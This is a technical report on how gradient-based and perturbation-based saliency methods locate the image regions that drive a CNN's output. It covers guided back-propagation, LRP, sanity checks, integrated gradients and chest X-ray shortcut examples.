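# Finding the image regions that drive a CNN's output: gradient back-propagation and sensitivity-based extraction

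## What it means for an image region to drive a CNN's output

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that takes an image and gives it a label, such as "ladybug" or "pneumonia". Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network, called weights, until its labels fit a large set of example images. Nobody can tell from the weights which part of a particular image decided its label, but two kinds of method estimate it. Gradient back-propagation methods work backward through the network to calculate the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when each pixel value changes very slightly. Sensitivity-based extraction hides or alters regions of the image, measures how much the output changes, and picks the regions that affect it most. Both usually produce a heat map, an image-sized grid of importance values, which many papers call a saliency map.

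### From pixels to a label, and back

A CNN receives an image as an array of numbers. In the common 8-bit format, each pixel in a greyscale image has a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour image has three such arrays, for red, green and blue (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a typical input size, therefore contains 150,528 numbers.

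A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across these numbers. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The sums for one filter form a feature map, which is high wherever the image resembles the pattern that the filter responds to. The next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of feature maps, so later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Between layers, a function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The maps also shrink as they pass through the network. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), the networks took chest X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels, and the last feature maps had 7 by 7 cells, or 49 for the whole chest.

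The final layer combines the feature maps into one number per class, the class score or logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores S₁, S₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(Sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

A class's score and its probability can move in opposite directions because every class's score appears in the softmax denominator. Suppose three classes have scores of 5, 3 and 1, which gives the first a probability of about 0.87. If hiding a region changes the scores to 4, 1 and 1, the first class's score falls by 1, but its probability rises to about 0.91 because the second class's score falls by 2. The hidden region therefore counts as evidence for the first class if we measure the score, but against it if we measure the probability.

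The forward pass computes the class scores from the pixels. The backward pass starts at one class score and works back layer by layer, using the chain rule to find how fast that score changes with each intermediate value and finally with each pixel. A ReLU's output is constant at zero for negative inputs, so no gradient passes back through it there. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights. Making a heat map leaves the weights fixed and uses the derivative of the score with respect to the pixels.

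### Three meanings of "drive"

"This region drove the output" can mean that a tiny change there moves the score, that removing the region lowers the score, or that the region is enough to produce the output by itself. Let x be the image, S(x) the score of the class in question, and f(x) the label the network gives. Hiding pixels means substituting a replacement value, such as black, blur or noise. Let hide(R) be the image with region R replaced, and keep(R) the image with everything except R replaced.

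- The gradient at pixel i is gᵢ = ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ.
- R is a necessary region if f(hide(R)) ≠ f(x): take it away and the label changes.
- R is a sufficient region if f(keep(R)) = f(x): leave only this and the label stays.

The last two definitions need a condition on size, because otherwise the whole image would count as sufficient. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, require that no smaller part of R meets the definition. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, set a stricter condition, that R be the smallest such region anywhere in the image, and use the terms "smallest sufficient region" and "smallest destroying region". For the same pair, *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) uses "supporting" and "deletion" regions, and *Building Reliable Explanations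 of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) uses "evidential" and "susceptive" ones. Many methods also use a graded form of necessity, the drop S(x) − S(hide(R)), which can be measured even when hiding R doesn't change the label.

Even with only two pixels, the three meanings can give different answers about the same function at the same point, all of them correct. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) illustrates how gradients can mislead with a function of two inputs whose gradients are zero wherever x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1. The simplest score of this kind is S = min(1, x₁ + x₂), which a single ReLU can produce. When both pixels are 1, both gradients are zero, so by the first meaning neither pixel matters. If either pixel is replaced with 0, the score is still 1, so each pixel is sufficient on its own and neither is necessary on its own. Replacing both lowers the score to 0, so the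 pair is necessary.

Much the same happens in photographs that contain the evidence more than once. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* points out that in a picture of several dogs, a region containing any one dog may be enough to keep the label, but hiding that dog leaves the others in view. Dabkowski and Gal show a picture of seals in which the smallest sufficient region contains parts of one face with whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise the animal from that region, but the classifier is over 90% confident of "seal". The region that must be removed to destroy the label is much larger, because it has to include all the evidence for seals.

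Kelly and Chockler show that a sufficient region can stop being sufficient when more of the original image is restored. In one of their examples, ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, labels a photograph "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46, and a small set of the photograph's pixels is enough to produce that label. Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph (10 according to the caption, 20 according to the text) changes the label to "adolescent newt", and restoring the rest changes it back to "ladybug". Whether a region is sufficient therefore depends on what surrounds it, and the definition above covers only the case where the rest of the image is fully hidden.

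The output also needs to be specified, because a claim that some patch "explains" a decision may concern the winning label or the strength of the prediction, and the patches can differ greatly in size. In another of their examples, the network classifies a picture as a wash basin with confidence 0.6. The sufficient pixels preserve that label with a confidence of only 0.04, which is still enough to rank first among many classes. A larger set, both sufficient and necessary, reaches 0.757, more than the full picture does. To reproduce the original 0.6, their algorithm needed 82% of the image, including pixels that lower the confidence.

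A serious remaining problem is that every way of hiding a region puts something new into the image. Dabkowski and Gal note that a plain green fill may provide evidence of grass, which may raise the probability of "giraffe". Whether a region is necessary or sufficient therefore always depends on what replaces the hidden pixels. The gradient avoids this problem because it considers only tiny changes to the image, but for the same reason it describes the network's behaviour only for images very close to the original.

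### Two approaches and the access they need

Computing a gradient requires access to the network's weights and the ability to run a backward pass, but one forward and one backward pass give a value for every pixel. Most region-changing methods need only the network's outputs for altered images, so they also work on a classifier that a company offers as a service without revealing its internals. These methods must test many altered images, and Dabkowski and Gal report that the iterative search for a region usually takes hundreds of steps. They can still be practical. Kelly and Chockler's algorithms, which use neither weights nor gradients, took about 6 seconds per image on a ResNet-50.

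Researchers have not always drawn the line in this place. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, an early survey of the field, discuss methods that extract the image regions which directly contribute to a CNN's output. They group together two methods that they say propagate gradients back to the image plane. One is Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at a late convolutional layer to weight that layer's feature maps. The other is the method of Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, which learns a mask, a grid specifying which parts of the image to keep or hide, to lower the class score as much as possible. Zhang and Zhu treat LIME separately, as a method that hides many random combinations of regions and fits a simple model to the results. They write that LIME extracts regions "highly sensitive to the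 network output", which reverses the relationship, since the output is sensitive to the regions.

Other papers classify Fong and Vedaldi's method differently. *Gradient Weighted Superpixels for Interpretability in CNNs* (2019) lists it with methods that perturb the image and treat the network as a black box, as Dabkowski and Gal had done two years earlier. The method is easy to misclassify because it uses gradients, and Fong and Vedaldi themselves present it as building on an earlier gradient method, while also discussing it beside techniques that edit the image and observe the effect. But they use the gradient to adjust the mask during optimisation, and the finished map shows which hidden pixels lowered the score, whereas Grad-CAM uses the gradient to calculate the map itself.

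The term "black box" is not quite accurate for Fong and Vedaldi's method. It adjusts a mask by gradient descent, which requires the derivative of the class score with respect to the mask, and that derivative passes through the network. The method therefore needs the same access as a gradient method, although it measures how changing a region affects the output, as region-changing methods do. It is better to classify methods by what their maps measure, because that determines what a bright patch means. On that basis, this method belongs to sensitivity-based extraction.

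Papers use the word "sensitivity" in different ways. "Sensitivity analysis" is a common name for the plain gradient. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) calls gradient back-propagation methods "sensitivity methods" and perturbation methods "salience methods", so a reader who carries these terms over to another paper may confuse the two families. From here on, this report uses "sensitivity-based extraction" only for methods that change regions and measure the result, also known as perturbation or occlusion methods, and never for gradients.

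### Faithful maps and plausible maps

A heat map is faithful if it shows what the network used, and plausible if it shows what a person would expect the network to use. The two properties often occur together, so people confuse them. Chest X-rays provide the clearest examples of heat maps that have one without the other.

Technicians place a small marker in the corner of a chest X-ray to show left or right. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained CNNs as was then usual, with COVID-19 images from one collection and images of healthy or otherwise ill patients from another. The markers differed in style between the collections. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from elsewhere. Some heat maps highlighted the lungs, as a radiologist would hope,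 but many highlighted the markers. The team then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The marker style common among positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, the other style lowered them, and both changes were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. This showed that the networks used the markers, so a heat map of the same decisions that highlighted only the lungs would have looked more plausible but been incomplete.

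Zhang and Zhu report a similar case in face photographs. A CNN trained to recognise lipstick barely changed its score when people masked the mouth or pasted in a different one, because it relied on other parts of the face whose appearance tended to go with lipstick in the training images. Most viewers would accept a heat map centred on the lips without question.

A map can look plausible for reasons that have little to do with the network's decision. *RoentMod* (2025) cites studies in which some heat maps stayed nearly identical after researchers randomised the network's weights, which suggests that those maps traced edges in the image. An outline of the heart or of a dog looks sensible whether or not the network uses it. A map's resolution also affects what it shows. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM maps of one network's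 correct predictions consistently highlighted clinically relevant areas. Finer gradient maps showed those areas along with heart-monitor wiring, tubes and printed annotations.

A heat map can also correctly show the most influential region but mislead about the rest of the image. Zech and colleagues trained a CNN to tell which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 images from one system. On individual images, their heat maps highlighted the metal marker in the corner, but the maps were scaled to show only the most influential regions. When the team examined the 49 cells of the last feature maps separately, an average of 35.7 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Covering the marker would therefore probably have changed the CNN's output very little.

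Researchers nevertheless infer what a network uses from how its maps look. *Computer-aided diagnostic for classifying chest X-ray images using deep ensemble learning* found that Grad-CAM maps for pneumonia mostly stayed within the lungs, and concluded that marks outside the lungs were not decisive. That may well be true of the networks in that study, but the maps alone cannot establish it. Altering the marks, as DeGrave and colleagues did, would test it.

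A plausible map also does not show that the label is correct. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) measured how strongly heat maps concentrated on the chest area, over 303,768 decisions for each of two networks. They then tested how well that concentration separated correct positive findings from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For the CNN, Grad-CAM's concentration scored 0.484 at the hospital that supplied the training images and 0.618 on images from Vietnam. The network's confidence margin scored higher on both, at 0.646 and 0.685, and adding the map to confidence-based error detection improved the score by at most 0.011. These results concern error detection and leave open how faithful the maps were, because a network can base its answer on the lungs, and the map can show this accurately, even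 when the diagnosis is wrong.

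## Sending the class-score gradient back to the pixels

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used a single backward pass through a CNN to rank an image's pixels by their influence on a class score. Their reasoning starts from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In such a classifier, the size of a pixel's weight shows how strongly that pixel can move the score. A CNN has no fixed weight for each pixel, but close to a particular image x₀ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient:

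S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + Σᵢ gᵢ (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ), with gᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ at x₀

Back-propagation carries the gradient of one class score, usually the highest, back to the input pixels. A colour image has three gradient values per pixel, and the map keeps the largest absolute value. If the gradients for red, green and blue are 0.02, −0.07 and 0.01, the pixel gets 0.07. The map discards the minus sign, which meant that less green would raise the score.

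Computing the whole map takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas nudging each input value of a 224 by 224 colour image in turn would take 150,529 forward passes.

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the maps could locate objects. They took the top 5% of pixels in each map as samples of the object and the bottom 30% as samples of the background, then used colour to extend the object region, because the map might mark only an object's most distinctive part. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, their method had an error of 46.4% with five guesses per image. The winning entry, which was trained on marked object locations, had an error of 29.9%. Their result is good for a network trained only on labels, but the colour step contributed to it, and the challenge measured how well a method finds objects, which may differ from what the network used.

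The gradient also differs from a pixel's contribution to the score. In a linear classifier, a pixel with value 0 adds nothing to the score, however large its weight. Multiplying each gradient by its pixel value gives a map called gradient × input, which equals the contribution in the linear case. In a CNN, both maps can miss evidence that has already raised the score to its limit, a problem called saturation.

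### Score, probability or loss

Software can just as easily differentiate the class's probability, or the loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce. For the usual cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_c, where c is the labelled class. Writing the probability out in terms of the scores gives L = −S_c + log Σₖ exp(Sₖ), and differentiating gives

∇L = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ∇Sₖ

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the pixels, and yₖ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. The gradient of the loss is therefore a mixture of the gradients of all the class scores.

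In the earlier example with scores of 5, 3 and 1, the first class had a probability of about 0.87. If it is the labelled class, the loss gradient is −0.13 times the first score's gradient, plus 0.12 times the second's, plus 0.02 times the third's. The runner-up has almost as much weight in the map as the labelled class. As the network's confidence approaches 1, all these multipliers approach 0, and at a confidence of 0.999 none is larger than 0.001 in magnitude. Rescaling each map to its own brightest pixel hides this shrinkage, but uncertain predictions dominate when raw maps are compared or averaged across images.

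The gradient of the probability is ∇p_c = −p_c ∇L, the loss gradient multiplied by a single number, so the probability and the loss give identical maps after taking absolute values and rescaling. The choice is therefore between the score, which shows what would raise or lower the evidence for one class, and the probability or loss, which shows what would change that class's lead over the other classes.

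Simonyan and colleagues used the class score rather than the class probability. When they generated artificial images to represent a class, they explained that an image can reach a high probability simply by lowering the other classes' scores. The score remains a standard choice, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, also treats it as the output to explain.

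Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, found a serious weakness in that choice. Adding the same function g(x) of the image to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax cancels whatever all the scores share. But it changes each score's gradient by ∇g, which can be anything. For example, if g is 100 times the brightness of the top-left pixel, the score map for every class will light up at that pixel. The added ∇g terms cancel in the loss gradient, because its multipliers on the score gradients add up to zero. They also cancel in the gradient of the difference between two class scores.

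*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows that tampering with VGG19, a widely used CNN, can badly distort heat maps computed from pre-softmax scores while leaving those computed after softmax unchanged. Differentiating the loss doesn't protect against every kind of tampering, though. Srinivas and Fleuret show that loss gradients can also diverge considerably while the loss values barely differ. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) describes networks trained so that their input gradients matched a meaningless patch in the top-left corner of each image, with no loss of accuracy.

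Most networks haven't been tampered with, and their score gradients usually pick out recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because a class score can be read as an estimate, on a logarithmic scale, of how typical an image is of its class. The gradient then shows which changes would make the image more typical. When they trained networks to bring this implicit estimate closer to the real distribution of images, the gradient maps became more structured and informative. Pushing the estimate away from the real distribution had the opposite effect. If they are right, a clear score map may partly reflect what the network has learned about how ladybugs look, rather than how it tells ladybugs from newts.

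### Three ways back through a ReLU

Plain gradient maps tend to be noisy, but changing only how the backward pass handles the ReLU makes them much cleaner. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus used a "deconvolutional network" to show which patterns in an image excite a given feature map. Simonyan and colleagues found that this method matches ordinary gradient back-propagation everywhere except at the ReLU. In 2014, Springenberg and colleagues combined the two ReLU rules into guided back-propagation.

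Suppose three units receive the values 2, −1 and 3 on the forward pass, and the signals −1, 4 and 2 from the layer above on the backward pass.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value entering the ReLU | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Signal from above | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| Passed on by the gradient | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Passed on by the deconvolutional network | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Passed on by guided back-propagation | 0 | 0 | 2 |

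The gradient blocks the signal at unit 2, where the value entering the ReLU is negative. The deconvolutional network ignores the forward values and blocks negative signals, so it blocks the −1 at unit 1. Guided back-propagation passes a signal only where both the forward value and the signal are positive.

Only the gradient rule gives the derivative of the score. The deconvolutional rule sends a strong signal through unit 2, which was off and contributed nothing to the output. Guided back-propagation drops unit 1, which was on and was lowering the score. Repeating this rule at every layer does not produce a map of only the evidence for the class, which would have been a reasonable justification for leaving out the evidence against it.

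### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces the gradient with a quantity called relevance. It divides the class score among the units in the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until it reaches the pixels. The pixel values add up to the original score, apart from what is absorbed by biases (constants that a layer adds to its sums) and small stabilising terms.

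LRP has several rules for dividing the relevance. Let aᵢ be the output of unit i and wᵢⱼ the weight from it to unit j in the next layer, so that unit i contributes aᵢwᵢⱼ to unit j. The αβ rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( α · [aᵢwᵢⱼ]⁺ / Pⱼ − β · [aᵢwᵢⱼ]⁻ / Nⱼ ) Rⱼ

Here [·]⁺ and [·]⁻ give the sizes of positive and negative contributions, respectively, and Pⱼ and Nⱼ are their totals at unit j. Setting α − β = 1 keeps the total relevance the same from layer to layer.

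Suppose a unit with relevance 6 receives contributions of 6, 3 and −3. Dividing the relevance in proportion to the contributions gives shares of 6, 3 and −3. With α = 1 and β = 0, the positive inputs receive 4 and 2, and the negative input receives 0. With α = 2 and β = 1, the shares are 8, 4 and −6. Each set adds up to 6, but the three resulting maps would look different.

These rules differ in how far they depart from the gradient. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) explain in *When Explanations Lie* that the simple proportional rule gives the same result as gradient × input in a network made only of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small area of a feature map). The αβ rule has no such equivalent. Its α = 1, β = 0 version, also called the z⁺ rule, is also used in deep Taylor decomposition and excitation back-propagation, so its strengths and faults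 apply to those methods too.

### Scrambling the weights

If a heat map shows what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a CNN's trained weights with random numbers in stages, from the output down towards the pixels, and made a new map at each stage. For Inception v3, a large CNN trained on ImageNet photographs, this took 17 stages. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact. They compared the maps using the rank correlation between pixel values, with and without their signs, and two measures of visual similarity.

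In a companion test, a new network trained on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. This network does no better than chance on new images, so a map of its decisions should differ from one for a network trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. The guided back-propagation map barely changed when the weights did, and the same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by Grad-CAM's. For the network trained on shuffled labels, the guided back-propagation map still assigned positive importance to most of a handwritten digit. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no network, and its output looked strikingly like some of the heat maps.

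Gradient × input and integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients between a reference image and the photograph, gave mixed results. The bird in the photograph was still visible in their maps after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The correlation ignoring signs stayed high, but the correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply a gradient by pixel values, so the image remains visible whatever the gradient is. For example, if a white digit sits on a black background, multiplying the pixels by random numbers still leaves zeros all around the digit.

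Later work corrected part of the result for guided back-propagation. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the guided maps identical even when the early layers were random. In their own runs, the maps still did not change when only the last layer was random. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) likewise found in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that training the convolutional layers of VGG-16, a 16-layer CNN, changed the guided map, while training the final dense layers made almost no difference. Guided maps therefore depend on the early weights but depend very little on the later ones, which turn image features into a decision.

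Sixt and colleagues found the same fault in many other methods, including the deconvolutional network, deep Taylor decomposition, excitation back-propagation and the common αβ versions of LRP. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) also reports LRP maps in which a bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomised. Methods that leave the gradient unmodified did better. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), all of them responded to random weights, as did DeepLIFT, which sends back the difference between the network's values for the image and for a reference image. DeepLIFT was also the only modified rule that passed Sixt and colleagues' tests.

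### Why guided back-propagation redraws the image

Nie and colleagues worked out what guided back-propagation does in an untrained network with one layer of random filters, a ReLU, and a final layer of random weights. For each small patch of the image, guided back-propagation sums the filters that were active on the patch and have a positive weight to the class score.

A filter is active when its pattern correlates positively with the patch. Active random filters have only this correlation in common, so when many of them are added together, their differences cancel and the patch remains. Repeating this across the image produces an approximate copy of the photograph, whichever class score the calculation started from. The plain gradient also uses only the active filters, but it adds some and subtracts others because the weights to the class score have both signs. The patch then cancels too,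 leaving random noise, which is the correct map for a network with random weights.

The effect depends on small filters. For filters covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, where each unit takes in the whole image, even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse copy than a CNN with 64 filters. The deconvolutional network produced noise in the simplest random CNN but copied the image when the CNN included max-pooling. This is because max-pooling mostly selects active units, which restores the condition that the deconvolutional rule leaves out.

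In a trained CNN, guided backpropagation and deconvolution copy only parts of the image. Early filters respond to edges and later ones to more specific patterns, so patches that match none of them drop out, including much of the background. The same patches remain for every class, so the map doesn't explain a particular class score, even though the main object stands out clearly. Nie and colleagues made a tiny change to a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the guided and deconvolutional maps stayed almost the same. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, gradient maps for two randomly chosen classes also differed much more than guided or deconvolutional maps did.

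### Why LRP can forget the class

The z⁺ rule fails for a different reason. At each layer, it divides relevance in positive shares, which amounts to multiplying by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues trace the failure to multiplying many of these matrices together.

Suppose a network has two units per layer, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one third to the other unit in that layer. If class A starts with all its relevance on the left unit, the split is (0.67, 0.33) after one layer, (0.56, 0.44) after two and (0.502, 0.498) after five. Class B starts with all its relevance on the right unit and reaches (0.498, 0.502) after five layers. The maps for the two classes are then nearly identical, although they started with no overlap, and further layers will bring them closer.

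Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches one that sends every starting signal in the same direction. The last layers can then change only the map's overall strength, and rescaling the map for display removes that difference. On VGG-16, their z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in the same photograph were almost indistinguishable. They also measured the similarity between maps for the correct class and a random class, where 1 means identical. Methods with this fault scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8.

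Allowing negative relevance can keep the classes apart, but a little isn't enough. In tests by Sixt and colleagues, the popular setting α = 2, β = 1 still converged. Larger values such as α = 5, β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16, but large values also made the maps noisy. DeepLIFT avoids convergence because it mixes positive and negative signals at every layer, and it converged too when Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing. Some LRP users recommend the proportional rule for the final dense layers and the αβ rule for the convolutional ones. This combination made VGG-16's maps respond to random weights, but mostly by making some areas brighter and others dimmer, while the details within each area stayed the same.

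The matrix argument doesn't apply to guided back-propagation, because that rule depends on the sign of the signal at every ReLU and so doesn't act as a fixed matrix. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a single theory for guided back-propagation, LRP and the related method RectGrad, and claims that this theory needs milder assumptions than the earlier explanations.

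### How much the randomisation test proves

Researchers disagree about how far to rely on the test, and Binder, Weber and colleagues published a paper in 2023 on the shortcomings of randomising a network from the top down. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. Passing it can't be sufficient, because a program that ignored the network and printed fresh random noise each time would pass perfectly, since no two of its maps would be alike.

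Noise makes the randomisation test harder to interpret for real methods too. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* suggests that random weights make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier. A gradient map could therefore change sharply under randomisation partly because of the added noise, and a method that produces smooth maps would look less sensitive.

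Some resemblance between the maps before and after randomisation is also legitimate. When randomisation starts at the output, the early layers keep their trained weights until the last stages, so they continue to respond to the same edges and textures. Even an untrained CNN responds to edges because of how convolution works. Adebayo and colleagues show that in a network with one random filter, the plain gradient outlines objects, since the pattern of active units changes where the image does. So a map that keeps some of the bird's outline hasn't necessarily failed the test, and the test has no threshold for how much of the outline may remain.

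The test's results can also conflict with those of occlusion tests, which hide the highlighted pixels and measure the effect. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* cites earlier work in which many modified methods performed well in occlusion tests even though their maps did not respond to changes in the weights. A plausible explanation is that most benchmark photographs contain a single main object, so a map that outlines the object will mark pixels the network needs, even if the map would have been the same for any other class. Sixt and colleagues give the same feature of the benchmarks as one reason the fault went unnoticed for so long.

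Comparing the maps for different classes therefore gives stronger evidence against the modified rules, and it needs no random weights. If a photograph contains a cat and a dog and the maps for "cat" and "dog" are the same, they can't show which region produced which label. On trained networks, guided back-propagation and z⁺ LRP both fail this test, and the plain gradient passes it.

### The backward pass as a game

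*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass as a game between two players who start at the class score and move down through the network one layer at a time. This framework expresses the gradient and αβ LRP in the same mathematics, so their backward calculations can be compared as well as the maps they produce.

In the version of the game that produces the gradient, the player whose turn it is decides at each unit whether to stop or continue. Continuing is worthwhile only if the unit was active, so the best strategy reproduces the ReLU. The game then moves to a random unit in the layer below, with larger weights making a unit more likely to be chosen, and crossing a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. Each path is weighted by the sizes of the weights along it. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the weighted paths that reach it on the first player's turn minus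 the sum of those that reach it on the opponent's. This is the chain rule written as a sum over paths, with the turn determining each path's sign.

For LRP, the players choose the next unit themselves. A temperature setting controls how evenly they spread their choices. At a temperature of 1, they choose each unit in proportion to its contribution. Positive and negative contributions form separate streams, weighted by α and β. The paper proves that the result equals αβ LRP exactly in ReLU networks. Lowering the temperature concentrates the paths on the largest contributions and sharpens the map.

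The framework gives each network a probability distribution over paths, so two networks can be compared by the distance between their distributions. This distance is 0 if they use the same paths equally often and 1 if they share no paths. In the test of Adebayo and colleagues, the distance jumped as soon as the first layer was randomized and stayed close to the value for a completely random network. The maps changed much more slowly. On VGG-16, maps from one LRP rule kept a rank correlation of 0.34 with the originals even after every layer was randomized. Across individual images, the similarity of the maps was almost unrelated to the distance between the path distributions, with absolute correlations of at most 0.19.

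Trained and random networks therefore process the signal differently even when their maps look alike, but adding up the paths at each pixel hides the difference. This identifies the problem but does not fix it, as the paper acknowledges, because a person looking at the heat map sees only the totals. The distance is also an easy test to pass, since the path probabilities come directly from the weights and scrambling the weights is almost bound to change them. The paper says that the measure still needs benchmarks to show its practical value.

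The paper also uses the game to design new maps, including versions of LRP with a lower temperature. The versions tuned to locate objects put more of their relevance inside the object's outline than the best existing method (0.685 against 0.613 on VGG-16, and 0.719 against 0.711 on ResNet-50). But existing LRP rules did better on both networks when the test was to alter the highlighted pixels and measure the effect on the output.

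## Averaging gradients along a path or over noisy copies

An input can have a gradient of zero even though it raised the output to its maximum. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x grows from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, a slight change in x has no effect, so the gradient is zero. Because of this saturation, the plain gradient map and gradient × input both assign x a score of zero, although x is the network's only input.

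### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, also uses gradients at points where the output was still rising. It follows a straight line from a reference image x′, usually black, to the photograph x. The images along the way are x′ + α(x − x′), with α going from 0 to 1. If the reference is black, these images are darker versions of the photograph.

By the chain rule, the score changes along this line at a rate of Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at the current image. Adding up these rates from start to finish gives the total change in the score:

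S(x) − S(x′) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ gᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Each term on the right is one pixel's integrated gradient, which is the pixel's average gradient along the line multiplied by the difference between its values in the photograph and the reference image. The integrated gradients therefore add up to the change in output, a property called completeness.

In the one-input example, with a reference of 0, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives x a contribution of 1, equal to the whole change in output.

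Software replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced steps. Five steps give 0.8 in this example, and 21 steps give 0.95. For real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value. If the contributions don't add up to the change in output, as completeness requires, the calculation needs more steps. Every step takes a forward and a backward pass, so the method takes far more computation than a plain gradient.

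For the earlier function S = min(1, x₁ + x₂), with both pixels at 1, integrated gradients from a black reference give each pixel 0.5. This split is sensible, but it doesn't show whether either pixel alone is sufficient or necessary.

The rule for dividing credit among inputs is partly a matter of convention. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) with inputs of 1 and 3 and a reference of 0 for both. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller value all along the line from the reference to the input. Another rule, from economics, switches the inputs from reference to actual value one at a time and averages over every order, which gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective".

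Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify integrated gradients with general requirements. For example, two networks that compute the same function should get the same map, which LRP and DeepLIFT cannot guarantee. They also claimed that integrated gradients are the only method of their kind to meet certain sets of requirements, but later papers found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give four revised sets of requirements that only integrated gradients meet. These results concern how to divide the change in output among the pixels for a given reference image, but not how to choose that image.

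### Choosing the reference image

Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a pixel with the same value in the input and the reference gets zero attribution, whatever its gradients. With a black reference, this applies to every black pixel. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) show an example in *XRAI*, where the map for a photograph of a black beetle leaves out the centre of the beetle and highlights the bright background. A white reference would have the same problem with white objects.

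Kapishnikov and colleagues combine a map made from a black reference with one made from a white reference, so that no pixel is excluded because of its brightness. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pixel of value 0.2 is 0.2 away from black and 0.8 from white, and these two distances add up to 1 for every pixel. Using several random references also avoids this exclusion, but the map then changes from run to run.

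Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with a score near zero and no visible signal, such as a black image. The second condition matters because an imperceptible change to a picture of a microscope can bring its "elephant" score to zero. Using that picture as the reference would leave traces of the microscope in the elephant's map.

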